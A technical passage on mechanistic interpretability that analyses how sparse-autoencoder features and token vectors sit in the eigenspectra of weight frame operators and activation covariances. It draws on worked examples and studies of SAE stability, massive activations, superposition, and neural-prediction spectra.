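This model matters most when the spectrum has a heavy tail. Suppose F has one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues near 1. The top eigenvalue is about half the sum, so the features have about half of their total squared length along the top direction, however they are arranged. In a large random arrangement with this spectrum, about a third of the features have more than half of their own squared length along that direction. Someone who looked only at the largest shares might mistake these features for evidence of learned localisation.

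WQ does not preserve the lengths of the features, and its columns have nearly equal lengths if the participation ratio of the spectrum is large. At a ratio of 200, their squared lengths vary by only about 10%. If the original lengths differ widely, a difference in D between W and WQ may therefore reflect only the lengths. To address this, one can group features of similar length and multiply each group by its own random orthogonal matrix. This preserves F exactly and the lengths approximately, but it also preserves each group's contribution to F, so it cannot detect an arrangement in those contributions.

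If a trained dictionary has much less slack than random directions but the same slack as WQ, the eigenvalues alone can explain the low slack. Less slack than WQ would indicate that individual features line up with the eigenspaces, unless differences in length explain it. The comparison fails for a tight frame, because every dictionary with the same F then has zero slack.

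## Features against the spectrum of activations

The frame operator F counts every feature equally, even if one is active on most inputs and another on one in a million. The spectrum of the activations also depends on how often features are active, how strongly, and in what combinations. A direction can therefore have one of the largest eigenvalues in the activations and one of the smallest in the weights.

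### From the dictionary to the activations

Let x be the list of feature strengths on an input, so that h = Wx, and let C be the covariance matrix of x. Its diagonal entry Cᵢᵢ is the variance of xᵢ, and its entry Cᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to be strong on the same inputs. Subtracting the average activation from h amounts to subtracting the average strengths from x, so the covariance of the activations is

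R = WCWᵀ

If the strengths are uncorrelated, C is zero off the diagonal and

R = Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ

This is the frame operator of the vectors √Cᵢᵢ wᵢ, which are the feature vectors multiplied by the standard deviations of their strengths. If all the variances are equal, R is a multiple of F. Otherwise frequent or strong features dominate the leading eigenvalues. In the toy model, a feature that is active with probability q has variance q/3 − q²/4, which is 0.031 for q = 0.1 and 0.0033 for q = 0.01. The more frequent feature contributes about nine times as much variance. Doubling a feature's strength quadruples its variance. But a feature that is always active at the same strength contributes none, because it only shifts the average activation.

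Set A, with the features (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), shows how far the two spectra can differ. Its weight spectrum is 2 and 1. Suppose that the strengths are uncorrelated, with variances 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Then

R = diag(0.5 + 0.5, 1) = diag(1, 1)

The activation spectrum is flat, so it doesn't show that two features share the horizontal axis while the third is alone on the vertical axis. Set B has the same frame operator F as set A, but with the same three variances its activation spectrum is 1.35 and 0.65. The activation spectrum can therefore differ between dictionaries with the same F, and it can also miss differences in crowding that are visible in F.

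Correlations between features also change the eigenvectors. In set A, let x₁ and x₃ have a covariance of 0.5 and leave everything else as it was. Then

R = [1 0.5; 0.5 1]

which has the eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5 along the two diagonals of the plane. Every feature now has half its squared length in each eigenspace of R, although the weights have not changed and every feature is localised with respect to F. If instead x₁ and x₂ are always equal, they cancel in h. The horizontal variance is then zero, even though F has its larger eigenvalue there.

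### Where a feature lies in the activation spectrum

The measure that Ivanov and colleagues define for weights works equally well with R in place of F. Let θₑ be an eigenvalue of R and Πₑ the projection onto its eigenspace. The shares

qᵢₑ = |Πₑwᵢ|² / |wᵢ|²

sum to 1, provided that the sum includes the eigenvalue zero if R has one. Statisticians call the eigenvectors of R principal components and number them from the largest eigenvalue down, so these shares show whether a feature lies in the leading or the trailing components. The mean of the measure is

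Σₑ qᵢₑθₑ = wᵢᵀRwᵢ / |wᵢ|²

This is the variance of the activations along the feature's direction. Dividing it by the sum of all the eigenvalues, counted with their multiplicities, gives the fraction of the layer's variance along that direction.

Other features can contribute to that variance. In set A with uncorrelated strengths, x₁ accounts for half of the variance along (1, 0). If the variance of x₂ rises from 0.5 to 4.5, this share falls to a tenth, but D₁ remains 1/2. For uncorrelated features, using the scaled vectors √Cᵢᵢ wᵢ in the formula for D corrects for such differences in activity.

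One can estimate R from a sample of activations, without a dictionary. A missing or mistaken feature changes F but not R. This makes the measure closer to the local density of states in physics. The vectors wᵢ still have to come from a dictionary.

### Features that are active together

Most toy-model studies draw the strengths independently, so C is diagonal. To study realistic correlations, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trained the same kind of autoencoder on inputs that recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Every feature was therefore known, and the correlations were those of real text.

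Without the ReLU, the best WᵀW is the projection onto the d leading eigenvectors of C, which is an old result. The rows of W are then perpendicular and of length 1, so F is the identity, whatever the correlations in the data. The eigenvalues of the activation covariance WCWᵀ, however, are the d largest eigenvalues of C. In this network, the measure relative to F is the same for every feature, and only the measure relative to R shows which features vary together.

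The squared overlap also treats all interference as harmful, which is wrong for correlated features. Suppose two features always have the same strength x, and both have the vector 1/√2 in a one-dimensional space. Then h = √2x, and each reading is h/√2 = x. Half of the reading is the feature's own signal and half is interference from the other feature. D is only 1/2 for both, even though sharing the dimension causes no error in either reading. Prieto and colleagues call such interference constructive.

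With a ReLU, the arrangement depends on the number of dimensions. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 features whose correlations followed a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle, as in the linear network. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, whose negative overlaps the ReLU removes, and with twelve they became perpendicular. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours the circular solution because filtering out interference requires vectors of about length 1. Their squared lengths sum to about n, the number of features, while those in the projection sum to only d, the number of dimensions.

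Both mechanisms appeared in the networks trained on text. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the month words formed a circle, and a linear decoder explained 98% of the variance of their inputs. The same network reconstructed "Beatles" better with its context than alone in 81% of the test passages that contained the word. In an 800-dimensional network, with the threshold for recovery set at half the variance, the 522 most frequent words were recoverable linearly and 4,073 others only with the ReLU. These networks are still autoencoders of word lists, and Prieto and colleagues have no full mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates.

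They also warn against inferring correlation between features from the shape they form. A network trained on modular addition arranges its numbers in a circle even though its inputs are uncorrelated, because it represents the sine and cosine of an angle as two linear quantities. Attributing a circle to correlations therefore requires checking how often the features are active together.

Correlations between inputs can also determine which features end up close to each other. When the inputs are independent, much of the arrangement is random. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the tables of cosines between class vectors in ten networks that differed only in their random seed. For 30 classes in ten dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' tables was 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.26 when they were correlated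 in pairs and 0.88 when they were all correlated.

### Bands of the unembedding matrix

The first experiments to locate signals in a language model's spectrum used the weights. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied LLaMa2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Cancedda divided the singular vectors of each model's unembedding matrix into 20 bands, from the largest singular values to the smallest. The singular vectors on the activation side are the eigenvectors of the token vectors' frame operator. Cancedda called activity in the last band, the final 5% of the vectors, "dark". It has little direct effect on the token scores.

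Removing this band did serious damage. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the feed-forward block of layer 3 adds a very long vector to the activation of the first token, and this vector lies almost entirely in the last band. Later attention heads use the first token as an "attention sink", which receives attention that isn't needed elsewhere. A sink should disturb the prediction as little as possible, which may be why its signal lies in directions that have little effect on the unembedding matrix's output.

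Cancedda tested this explanation on 405 prompts. Filtering only the first token raised the loss sharply, as the earlier filtering had, but swapping the other tokens' dark components between prompts did not. Removing a quarter of the singular vectors after layer 12 raised the average loss per token only from 2.47 to 2.74, as long as the last band was kept.

A direction's rank in the weight spectrum is thus a poor guide to its size in the activations. Later work found that very large values in a few coordinates, called massive activations, implement attention sinks in many models and can account for most of the variance in a layer. The same kind of signal therefore appears to lie near the bottom of the unembedding's spectrum and at the top of the activation spectrum, though the evidence is indirect because the studies examined different models.

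### Autoencoder directions and principal components

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, checked whether the features that are active most often lie along the leading principal components. They studied Gemma 2 2B, using publicly released SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer, and called a feature dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Many dense features formed nearly opposite pairs, with each member covering one half of a line.

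One such pair consistently lay close to the first principal component, with a cosine above 0.75 and therefore a share qᵢₑ above 56%. The other dense features lay mostly outside the span of the first five components. This is compatible with the covariance formula, because a feature that is often active can still have a small or nearly constant strength.

Some dense features aligned instead with the trailing end of the unembedding's spectrum. At layer 25, only 0.4% of the SAE's features had encoder vectors substantially aligned with the last ten singular directions, but three quarters of these were dense, and they made up 40% of all dense features in that SAE. Removing the direction of one pair of features changed the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. The effect shrank when Sun and colleagues held the final normalisation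 factor fixed, which suggests that the model uses this direction to regulate its confidence.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examined the first principal component much more closely, in ten language models. In the middle layers, this component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. For every SAE feature, Delisle and Tan computed the squared cosine between its decoder vector and the component, which is the feature's share qᵢₑ at the largest eigenvalue. Most features had a share below 1%. Between 38 and 106 features per model, about 1% of those in use, had intermediate shares and jointly reconstructed the component; Delisle and Tan call these features tiles. Only five of the ten dictionaries contained a feature with a share of 60% or more. Four of them had one such feature, and Gemma 2 2B had two.

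Set B shows why an SAE might use tiles. To reconstruct the arrow (1, 0), it can use the feature (1, 0) with coefficient 1, or the features (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 with coefficients of 0.71 each. In the second case the vertical parts cancel. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest coefficients for each input, so its loss is the same for both solutions as long as both fit within k. A penalty on the sum of the coefficients favours the first solution, because its sum is 1 and the second's is 1.41.

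The cancellation also distorts estimates of a feature's importance. Delisle and Tan measured importance by setting one coefficient to zero and recording how much the language model's loss increased. Tiles dominated the top of the resulting ranking in the most affected models. In four models, removing only the part of a top feature perpendicular to the first component reproduced 88% to 100% of the average increase in loss. Most of the increase therefore came from disrupting the cancellation rather than from losing the first component.

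A component of this size makes the mean of the activation measure hard to use. In the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, the first component holds about 99.9% of the variance, and the other 3,583 dimensions hold the rest. If a feature has 1% of its squared length along the first component, that part accounts for practically all of the variance along the feature. As with a direction common to all features of a dictionary, an analysis should therefore give results with and without this component, or report the individual shares.

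The first component's share of the variance also depends on which tokens are included. Leaving out the first position of each text reduced the share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but it remained at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The share can also vary by layer. In Pythia 1.4B, it was only 11% in the final layer, compared with 93% to 94% at two earlier layers. Anyone reporting that a feature lies in the leading components should therefore specify the layer, the text and how they treated the first token.

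SAE features can also align with several components. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) analysed AlphaEarth, a set of numerical descriptions of places on Earth. For five of the six leading components, the closest of 1,024 decoder vectors belonged to one of the six features that contributed most to the reconstruction. The cosines ranged from 0.51 to 0.79, which means that 26% to 62% of a decoder vector's squared length lay along the component. This is probably because an SAE is trained to reduce squared error, which it can reduce most along directions of large variance.

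This tendency grows with the number of active coefficients an SAE may use. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) noted that an SAE with nearly as many active coefficients as dimensions could learn the principal components. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, SAEs began to learn many dense features at about 256 active coefficients, and the effect was pronounced at 512. Alignment with the leading components can therefore reflect the SAE's settings as well as the model.

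### What the autoencoder leaves out

The formula R = WCWᵀ holds exactly only if the dictionary reconstructs the whole activation. An SAE leaves an error e, so R also contains the covariance of e and its covariance with Wx. The standard score for this error is the fraction of variance unexplained, which a dominant first component can make look very small. If that component holds a fraction s of the variance, then

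total unexplained = s × (unexplained along it) + (1 − s) × (unexplained elsewhere)

Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. Across the models they tested, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%. Reconstructing R from an SAE's vectors and coefficients would therefore distort the trailing part of the spectrum most. Estimating R from the activations themselves avoids this problem.

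*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the activation could predict a large fraction of an SAE's error. It divided the error into features absent from the dictionary, other linearly predictable error, and a nonlinear remainder. Further SAEs had more difficulty learning the nonlinear part, which suggests that it contains fewer undiscovered features. Some of what an SAE misses may therefore never appear in a per-feature analysis, however large the dictionary.

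### How much depends on the autoencoder

The main objection to these measurements is that the directions may come from the SAE rather than the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. When the SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features reappeared in another run. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE provides a useful decomposition of activation space, not a list of features the model truly uses. Other researchers had found that SAE features also change as the dictionary grows.

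The training objective can directly change a feature's place in the activation spectrum. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the coefficients to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the number of features with 1% to 30% of their squared length along the first component rose from 65 to 1,307 per run. The language model was unchanged. Sparsity and the error outside that component changed by less than 1%, so the difference would hardly have shown in the usual scores.

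Much of a dictionary does recur across training runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active coefficients. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run contained a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of the features were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Extending training to 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable fraction only to about 8%. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable group largely disappeared, so the recurrence reflects something the model has learned.

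Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable features matter more, since masking them damaged the reconstruction and the language model's predictions far more than masking four times as many unstable ones. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of a random 50. Both results can be true despite the apparent conflict, because tiles make up only about 1% of the features and so have little effect on a comparison of large random groups, but they dominate the very top of a ranking. Over whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence.

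They could also remove much of the instability at the top of the ranking. Training SAEs on activations without the first component, then adding it back afterwards, raised the recurrence of the 50 most important features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Excluding from the ranking all features with a share of 1% or more along that component worked about as well. But recurrence over the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so the first component explains which features fail at the top but not why so many fail elsewhere.

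Sun and colleagues tested dense features more directly by removing their subspace from the activations at layer 25 and training a new SAE, which learned almost no dense features. Removing the subspace of an equal number of other features did not have this effect. Changing the sparsity or size of the dictionary did not eliminate the features aligned with the first component or add many more. The dense features therefore depend on a real property of the activations, although the exact vectors within the subspace may still be arbitrary.

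Agreement between runs is not enough to show that the vectors are right. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, SAEs with a penalty on the coefficients had almost no unstable features, but they explained 83% of the variance, while TopK SAEs of similar sparsity explained 89%. An objective can lead all runs to the same solution even if that solution doesn't match the model's own features. Shared starting values can have the same effect. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes another way to make runs agree, attributes the reported stability of one earlier type of SAE to the runs' shared initial values.

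Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features are different bases for the same subspace. In a synthetic test with 32 dimensions, they placed 20 of 100 true features in a common plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The evidence for GPT-2 is less direct. The unstable vectors have an effective rank of about 60% of the dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal, so overlap between runs is weak evidence. More convincingly, a linear classifier trained to recognise unstable vectors in one run worked almost as well in another.

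If only the subspace recurs, the measure should describe the subspace. Let P be the projection onto an m-dimensional span of features. Its share in eigenspace e of R is

tr(PΠₑ) / m

For a single feature, this share equals qᵢₑ. Suppose that R has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5 along the coordinate axes, and that two SAEs represent the same plane, one with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other with (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Both features are localised in the first SAE and delocalised in the second, but the plane's share in each eigenspace is one half for both SAEs.

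## Comparing models feature by feature

The choice of SAE can change a feature's spectral measure even within one model. Two models may also differ in width, weight scale and the axes along which they happen to represent things. Comparing them requires quantities that do not depend on these differences, or a way to correct for them.

### Changes of coordinates, scale and size

Reordering the features or rotating activation space leaves every spectral measure unchanged. Other changes to a dictionary can affect the measures:

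| Change to W | Eigenvalues | Shares | D | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the features | same | same | same | same |
| Rotate activation space | same | same | same | same |
| Multiply W by a number c | times c² | same | same | same |
| Include every feature twice | times 2 | same | half | half |
| Apply a general invertible matrix A | change | change | change | same |

A general A changes lengths and angles, and with them the eigenvalues, the shares and D. It does not change the leverage. If F has full rank, the leverage of Aw in the new dictionary is

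(Aw)ᵀ(AFAᵀ)⁻¹(Aw)
= wᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹F⁻¹A⁻¹Aw = wᵀF⁻¹w

The result also holds at lower rank, because the leverages are the diagonal entries of the projection onto the row space of W, and AW has the same row space.

This matters when a model has normalisation weights, the learned factors that multiply each coordinate of an activation. Folding these factors into the next matrix leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but it multiplies each coordinate of every feature vector by its own factor, which is a general invertible map. Suppose the factors are 1 and ½ for set B, whose features are (1, 0), (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Folding changes the second feature to (1, ½)/√2 and F to diag(2, ¼). The feature's share at the larger eigenvalue rises from 50% to 80% and its D falls from 0.67 to 0.38, while its leverage stays at 0.75. Two research groups can therefore report different localisation for the same model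 if only one of them folds the factors.

A suitable A can saturate any dictionary. With A = F^(−1/2), the new frame operator is the identity on the span of the features, so every feature is localised and each Dᵢ equals the leverage of feature i. Saturation and localisation therefore depend on the coordinates as well as the dictionary, and a study has to justify its choice of coordinates.

Leverage alone is not enough for comparing features, because every leverage is 1 when the features in a dictionary are linearly independent, however strongly they overlap. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) gives a reason to prefer measures that are unchanged by rotations but not by all invertible linear maps. If the distribution of a network's random initial weights is the same in every direction, training it on rotated activations produces the same distribution of training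 runs as training it on the original ones. An arbitrary linear map would change that distribution, so lengths and angles carry information about how training proceeds. The argument applies to plain gradient descent and holds only approximately for optimisers such as Adam, which adjust each coordinate separately.

Comparisons also need to correct for the number of features. Since the Dᵢ add up to at most d, their average cannot exceed d/n. An SAE with 64,000 features has a lower average D than one with 16,000 features on the same layer when both use all the available capacity. The rescaled value nDᵢ/d averages at most 1 for both. It also stays the same if a dictionary includes every feature twice, since n doubles and each Dᵢ halves.

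This rescaling doesn't remove every effect of size. For random unit vectors in 2,000 dimensions, the average of nD/d is 0.89 with 16,000 features and 0.97 with 64,000. Larger SAEs may also split some features into several similar ones and leave others alone, which changes the eigenvalues and the shares. It is therefore best to compare dictionaries with the same n/d where possible.

### A procedure

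A comparison of two models can proceed as follows.

1. Fix the type of layer, its relative depth, the dictionary method and the ratio n/d. Treat normalisation weights and any direction common to all features in the same way in both models.
2. Divide the positive eigenvalues of each frame operator by their mean, so that 1 stands for average crowding.
3. Compare the distributions of nDᵢ/d and of the coefficient of variation over all features, together with the distribution of feature lengths.
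4. Match individual features across the models, using information other than their spectral measures.
5. Compute the distance between the spectral measures of each matched pair.
6. Repeat the analysis with other random seeds and with null models.

Steps 2 and 3 are closely linked when all features have length 1 and F has full rank. The mean eigenvalue of F is then n/d, so nDᵢ/d is the reciprocal of the feature's mean rescaled eigenvalue. If nDᵢ/d is 0.5, the feature lies in directions twice as crowded as average. The coefficient of variation shows whether the feature lies at one level of crowding or spreads over several.

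For step 4, token vectors have an obvious match if both models use the same vocabulary, but SAE features don't. One option is to run both models on the same text and pair the features whose activations correlate most strongly. Many features will have no good match, and the study should report how many, because features that recur across models may differ systematically from those that don't.

The Wasserstein distance suits step 5. It is the least movement that turns one distribution into the other, counting the amount moved times the distance it travels. For distributions on a line,

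distance(μ, ν) = ∫ |Gμ(λ) − Gν(λ)| dλ

where Gμ(λ) is the total share of μ at eigenvalues up to λ. There is no need to decide which eigenspace in one model corresponds to which in the other, and a small difference between two eigenvalues costs little.

The distance can also distinguish features that have the same D. A colour vector from the 120-degree triangle has its whole measure at 3/2, while (1, 1)/√2 in set B has half at 2 and half at 1. Both have D = 2/3. Turning one measure into the other moves all of the squared length, which totals 1, by ½, so the distance is ½, or 1/3 after dividing the eigenvalues by their mean of 3/2.

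On heavy-tailed spectra, a few large eigenvalues can dominate the distance. Moving 1% of a feature from eigenvalue 1 to eigenvalue 100 gives a distance of 0.99, nearly as much as moving the whole feature from 1 to 2. Using log λ instead of λ reduces these distances to 0.046 and 0.69. The logarithm also gives more weight to differences among very small eigenvalues, so both versions are worth reporting.

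The distance between the measures of matched features should be compared with several baselines. Reassigning the matches at random shows how far apart the measures of unrelated features are. If true matches are no closer than these, the measures contain nothing specific to the features. Two training runs of the same model with different seeds show how much variation to expect without any real difference, and two SAEs trained on one model show how much of that variation comes from the SAE. The null model with random directions shows what the lengths alone would produce, and the one with randomly mixed features WQ shows what the eigenvalues alone would produce. All 50,000 features of one model come from a single training run, so together they count as one sample for a claim about a kind of model.

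### Average overlaps in models of different widths

The closest evidence about language models comes from studies of overlaps and behaviour, not spectra. Liu and colleagues compared the output matrices of four model families: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), Pythia (70 million to 12 billion) and GPT-2 (all four sizes). They scaled each token's vector to length 1, computed the overlap of every pair and found that the mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d.

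Although they measured overlaps, this average depends only on the spectrum of the rescaled matrix. If q is the mean squared overlap between different vectors of length 1, then

average of 1/Dᵢ = 1 + (n − 1)q

participation ratio = n / (1 + (n − 1)q)

Their result therefore says that the participation ratio grows with width. It does not say how individual tokens lie in the spectrum.

The 1/d trend also fits arrangements as different as random directions and tight frames. Every feature in a tight frame is localised, while random features spread over many eigenspaces. Yet with 50,000 vectors in 4,000 dimensions, the mean squared overlap is 0.00025 for random directions and 0.00023, the lowest possible value, for a tight frame. This 8% difference is too small to see in a rough trend across models.

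The same researchers trained toy networks with 1,000 features of unequal frequency and 10 to 100 dimensions, using a modified weight decay to make the networks represent all the features. The features fell into two groups, a split that an average over all of them can hide. The more frequent features tended to have vectors longer than 1, and their mean squared overlap was close to the lowest value possible. The others had shorter vectors and larger overlaps on average. Comparing D and vector length for each token could test whether language models contain similar groups.

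Liu and colleagues also evaluated the models on four collections of text and fitted the loss as a constant plus a multiple of 1/dᵃ, where the constant depends on the model family and the text. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the value of 1 that their toy model predicts when superposition is strong. Shi and colleagues object that measuring the output matrix does not show what makes the loss fall in the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues concede that they cannot separate the effect of width from that of depth, because wider models are usually deeper. Even in the toy models of *Emergent phases of superposition*, the loss falls as 1/d only above a critical width, at which the network begins to represent every feature.

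### Pairs of features and their effects on behaviour

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, looked for overlaps between features that recur across models. They used published SAEs with 32,768 features each for Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. Using short descriptions of every feature written by a language model, they found pairs with unrelated meanings but a high cosine between their vectors. They then changed activations or prompts in ways associated with one feature of a pair and measured whether the model's predictions moved towards the other. When they moved activations along SAE vectors in the two small models, the effect grew with the cosine.

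The evidence that such patterns carry over to larger models is weaker. In one set of tests, researchers added text associated with interfering features from the small models and counted how often words of the target type entered the 30 most likely predictions. The tests covered places, numbers and science in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 9B. Text for strongly interfering features beat random text in all nine cases, but by only 0.3 to 6 percentage points. Text for the target itself gained 13 to 32 points in eight of the nine. In two cases, text for weakly interfering features beat text for strongly interfering ones. Even in the small models, from which the pairs came, text for strongly interfering features did worse than random text in two of six cases, and the effect was not noticeable for several other types of target.

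Gong and colleagues also asked whether the shared pairs have a hidden connection in meaning. Among 459,229 pairs that overlapped in both small models, two other language models together found a plausible association in only 27.7%. In a stricter test, a language model compared each of 3,800 strongly overlapping pairs with a pair whose descriptions were equally dissimilar but whose cosine was lower. It judged the strongly overlapping pair to be more related 64.3% of the time, against 50% by chance. This supports a modest version of their claim, made on a conference slide, that superposition in language models "is NOT random".

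These results concern pairs of features, and a single pair barely affects D. An SAE with 32,768 features of length 1 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions has an average 1/D of at least 32,768/768, or about 43. One overlap of 0.4, the threshold for the shared pairs, adds only 0.16 to a feature's 1/D. Two models could therefore share many such pairs but have different distributions of D, or share none and have the same distribution.

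In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) studied the effect of overlap more directly by changing it in Gemma 2 2B. They fine-tuned an SAE with 65,536 features at the middle layer, adding a penalty on the squared overlaps between its decoder vectors. They then froze these vectors, routed the model's activations through the SAE and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems. They compared no penalty with three penalty strengths, each ten times the previous one. The squared overlaps fell as the penalty rose, and accuracy on school mathematics problems did not change significantly.

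To test whether changing one feature affected anything else, they found 12 features for male first names and swapped one for another in 30 problems, which gave 3,960 cases. The inserted name appeared in the answer in 74.9% of cases with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without one. The model solved the problems about equally often in both versions.

Two other measures improved only with the strongest penalty. With no penalty, the answers before and after a swap shared a sequence of words that covered 76.3% of the original answer on average. The two weaker penalties lowered this figure to 74.6% and 73.0%, and the strongest raised it to 77.3%. The SAE features active in the two answers also differed more with the weaker penalties than with none, and least with the strongest. Miller and colleagues call the results for the weaker penalties inconclusive. They trained one SAE per penalty in this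 experiment, and their error bars reflect only the choice of examples, so some of the differences may come from variation between training runs.

Their theory connects the experiment to D. Suppose that each feature has length 1 and that the model reads features along their own vectors. Raising feature j by δ then changes the readings of all other features by amounts whose squares add up to

δ² Σₖ≠ⱼ (wⱼ · wₖ)² = δ²(1/Dⱼ − 1)

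Miller and colleagues average this quantity over the dictionary to bound the total disturbance. It also implies that, within a single SAE, changing a feature with a high D should disturb other features less than changing one with a low D. They did not test this prediction, but doing so would avoid comparing different training runs.

The penalty should also affect the spectra. Among dictionaries of length-1 vectors, tight frames have the smallest sum of squared overlaps, and every feature in them has D = d/n. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, d/n is only 0.035. "Almost orthogonal" therefore describes typical pairs of features, whose overlaps can be as small as about 0.02, not a feature's total overlap with the dictionary. A strong enough penalty would bring every feature's slack close to zero and give all features nearly the same measure. Miller and colleagues measured overlaps in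 samples of 1,024 features but did not measure the eigenvalues, so it is unknown how far their SAEs moved in this direction.

### Equal scores with different spectral profiles

The closest published analogue to comparing spectral measures comes from neuroscience. In *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) studied how well image networks predict the activity of neurons in visual cortex. For each of 516 layers from 32 networks, they fitted a linear regression from the layer's activations to the recorded responses of four brain areas, V1, V2, V4 and IT, which process increasingly complex properties of an image.

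Let X be the table of activations, with one row per image. The eigenvectors of XXᵀ are patterns of activity across the images, and sₖ is the share of the brain responses' variance that lies along the k-th pattern. The list of sₖ and eigenvalues λₖ has the same form as a spectral measure, with brain responses in place of a feature. After training the regression on p images, the expected error, as a fraction of the responses' total size, is

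E = Σₖ sₖeₖ, where eₖ = c² / ((1 − γ)(pλₖ + c)²)

The numbers c and γ depend on the eigenvalues, on p and on the regression's penalty for large coefficients, but not on the brain data. The regression needs fewer images to learn patterns with larger eigenvalues. A network therefore predicts brain responses well if they lie mostly along patterns with large eigenvalues. The formula matched the measured errors with an R² of 0.97 for V4 and IT and 0.90 for V1 and V2.

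Canatar and colleagues then split the error into two factors. Writing bₖ for sₖeₖ, they defined

radius = √(Σbₖ²)

dimension = (Σbₖ)² / Σbₖ²

so that E is the radius times the square root of the dimension. An error of 0.4 can come from a single pattern, with radius 0.4 and dimension 1, or equally from four patterns, with radius 0.2 and dimension 4.

Layers with similar prediction errors did differ in radius and dimension. Canatar and colleagues compared two versions of the network ResNet50, one of which was trained on images altered to mislead it. The two versions had nearly the same error for V2, V4 and IT, but training on altered images led to a larger radius and a smaller dimension, so fewer patterns accounted for the error. The networks still varied less than Canatar and colleagues had expected. The participation ratio of the eigenvalues, which does not depend on where the responses lie,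 did not correlate well with the error.

They also separated the effects of eigenvalues and eigenvectors by combining the λₖ of one network with the sₖ of another in the formula. For area IT, they did this with a trained and an untrained ResNet50. The untrained network's eigenvalues decayed much faster, but the predicted error was low whenever the sₖ came from the trained network, whichever eigenvalues they used. For V1, they compared early and late layers and found instead that the eigenvalues of early layers gave lower errors regardless of the sₖ.

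This study comes closer than the other three to a full comparison because it measures spectra, the position of a target within them and predictive performance. It shows that a single score can hide different spectral profiles in trained networks, and that comparing eigenvalues alone can be a mistake. But the targets are brain responses, not features of the networks. The study also combines one network's eigenvalues with another's sₖ by calculation, and a trained network with those properties may not exist.

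### Equal spectra with different localisation

Ivanov and colleagues make a claim in the other direction, that models with similar heavy-tailed spectra can differ in localisation. Sets A and B prove that this is possible for matrices, and a larger example extends the proof to a skewed spectrum. The example has 16 features of length 1 in five dimensions, with eigenvalues 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. One dictionary with this spectrum places eight features on the first axis, four on the second, two on the third and one on each of the others. All its features are localised, and their D values add up to 5.

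The second dictionary uses five rows of a 16 × 16 Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are perpendicular. The rows are multiplied by √(8/16), √(4/16), √(2/16), √(1/16) and √(1/16), and the resulting columns are the features. The eigenvalues and the feature lengths are the same as before, but every feature has half its squared length at eigenvalue 8, a quarter at 4 and an eighth at each of 2 and 1. Every D is 0.19, and the total is only 2.98. No feature is localised, although every global summary is the same for both dictionaries.

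A brief literature search found no study showing such a difference in trained networks. Liu and colleagues measured an average that the spectrum determines, while neither Gong and colleagues nor Miller and colleagues computed spectra. Canatar and colleagues located targets in the spectra of trained networks but did not compare networks with matching eigenvalues.

Methods that fix a layer's singular values during training would allow a controlled test. *ISO* (2026) proves that two layers of the same size with the same singular values differ only by orthogonal factors on the left and right. If the columns are the features, only the right factor can change their localisation, because it mixes them.

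*Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation* (2025) describes an earlier approach that keeps a layer's random initial weights and learns one rotation for all its neurons together. Such a network can learn a task, but training cannot change any overlap between its neurons' weight vectors, so their spectral measures stay exactly as they were at initialization. The paper's own approach is more flexible because it preserves only the singular values, so the overlaps can change.

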